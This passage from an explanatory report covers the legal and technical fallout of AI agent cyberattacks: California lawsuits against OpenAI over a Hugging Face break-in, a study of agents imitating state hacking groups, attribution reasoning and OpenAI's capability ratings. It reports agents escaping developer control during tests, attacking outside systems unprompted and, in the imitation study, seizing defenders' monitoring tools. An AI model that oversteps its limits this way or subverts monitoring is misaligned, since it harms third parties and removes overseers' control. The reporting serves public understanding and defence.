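British law may have a similar gap. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the country's computer-misuse law dates from 1990, and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a dangerous system should be an offence. Such an offence would fit the July attack better than one based on intentional access. But courts would have to decide how much care is enough, which is difficult when the companies running the tests don't yet know what their models can do.

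### The lawsuits in California

Two civil cases avoid some of these difficulties. In one, filed in September 2026, the New York non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) asked a state court in San Francisco to bar OpenAI and its agents from accessing computers without authorisation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that the group wants no damages. The group relies on California's anti-hacking law and on AB 316, a state law that bars companies from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously.

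AB 316 takes away a defence, but LASST still has to prove its case. The Ninth Circuit thought Amazon's claim under the same anti-hacking law would probably fail too, because that law also covers a person who accesses a computer or causes access. The word "causes" could help LASST, since OpenAI's test did cause the attack in the everyday sense. LASST must also show that it has a right to sue, and it says the attack forced it to divert staff and money. Hugging Face isn't a party to the suit. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

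California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a broader case on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms or endangers a community. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given the models, the flawed test environment and the lack of oversight. These claims fit what happened more naturally than a claim of hacking by OpenAI, because they concern how the company ran its tests and don't depend on anyone having wanted to enter Hugging Face.

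International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that California is seeking court orders, the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. The complaint says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were not 80 confirmed attacks on other companies. OpenAI told CBS News Bay Area that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the state's claims.

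Any penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. Each defendant would owe $1.75 million if each of 700 agents counted as a separate violation, but $2,500 if the whole attack counted as one. Either sum is trivial for OpenAI, so an order restricting how it tests models would matter much more.

### Identifying attackers by their techniques

Investigators also use techniques to work out who carried out an attack. Security companies track many advanced persistent threats (APTs), which are skilled groups that usually work for a state. ATT&CK has a page for each group that lists its known techniques. If an intrusion resembles one group's past work, that is evidence that the group did it.

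In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could imitate such groups. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 instructions based on the ATT&CK pages of five groups: three Russian ones, the Chinese group APT41 and North Korea's Lazarus. Each imitation attacked both simulated networks from *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* once against each of the two AI defenders, for 20 sessions in total. At the technology company, every imitation took over at least two machines. The share of techniques used by each imitation that appeared on its group's page ranged from 55% for Lazarus (21 of 38) to 80% for the Russian group APT29 (33 of 41).

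The researchers conclude that almost anyone with a capable model could now make an attack look like a particular state's work. The percentages don't establish this, because there is no comparison with an agent that wasn't imitating anyone. The groups' pages are long and include common steps, such as scanning a network and guessing passwords, so an ordinary agent might match 60% of APT28's page by accident. It would also help to know how closely the Lazarus imitation matched the Russian groups' pages, since a good imitation should match its own group's page much better than the others.

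Other results suggest that the imitations were rather poor. All 20 sessions began with the same three techniques. In eight of the ten sessions at the technology company, the agents took over the defenders' own monitoring tool and used it to control machines, whichever group they were imitating. None used custom malicious programs, encrypted control channels or methods of destroying evidence, which investigators often rely on to tell groups apart. Balassone and colleagues write that the agents' traces had little in common with their assigned profiles and were so generic that they were hard to attribute.

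Attribution gets harder when different attackers' methods look alike, whether they are deliberately copying a group or just using the same popular model. Suppose investigators think there is an even chance that group A carried out an attack. They then find a pattern that appears in 80% of A's attacks and only 10% of other attackers' attacks. The probability that A did it rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%. If agents make the pattern common, so that it also appears in 60% of other attackers' attacks, the probability is only 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6), or about 57%.

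The experiment used only one attacking model and mainly one agent framework, and more than half of the researchers work at Alias Robotics, the company that makes the framework. A language model drafted each session's list of techniques, which a person then checked. Early tests with another framework reproduced the distinctive techniques of two of the five groups. Different models might have their own habits, so techniques could help investigators identify the model even when they no longer reveal who is using it.

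Investigators also have other evidence. Anthropic linked GTG-1002 to China through the group's network, choice of targets and working hours. The group's standard open-source tools would have been little help in identifying it. At Hugging Face, the agents left behind the name of an OpenAI server. A careful attacker could hide or fake some of this evidence too, but that would take more than copying instructions from a public web page.

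### Rating a model and classifying an attack

Some of the alarming labels in news reports, such as "Critical", apply to models. "Critical" is the top level on OpenAI's scale for rating its models' hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

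OpenAI uses the rating to decide which precautions to take. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was then unreleased. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring Astra's reasoning during training and testing. It later rated both Astra models Critical.

A model's rating doesn't measure how serious an incident was. GPT-6.2 Astra took no part in the Hugging Face attack, but some of the agents that did ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated one level lower. Astra took over the Zero Energy network in every run, but harmed nobody because the company was simulated. That test also covered only one network, so it is better evidence for the second route to Critical than for the first, which requires success against many real systems.

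The rating also leaves out how likely a model is to attack someone without being asked. In AISI's simulated challenges, Mythos 5 tried to attack outsiders about twice as often as GPT-6 Astra, which a test of hacking skill wouldn't show. The risk also depends on how well the target is protected. The Medicare portal was outdated and exposed to the internet, so an agent needed far less than Critical ability to run commands on it. A regulator that required incident reports only for models rated Critical might never have heard about that break-in.
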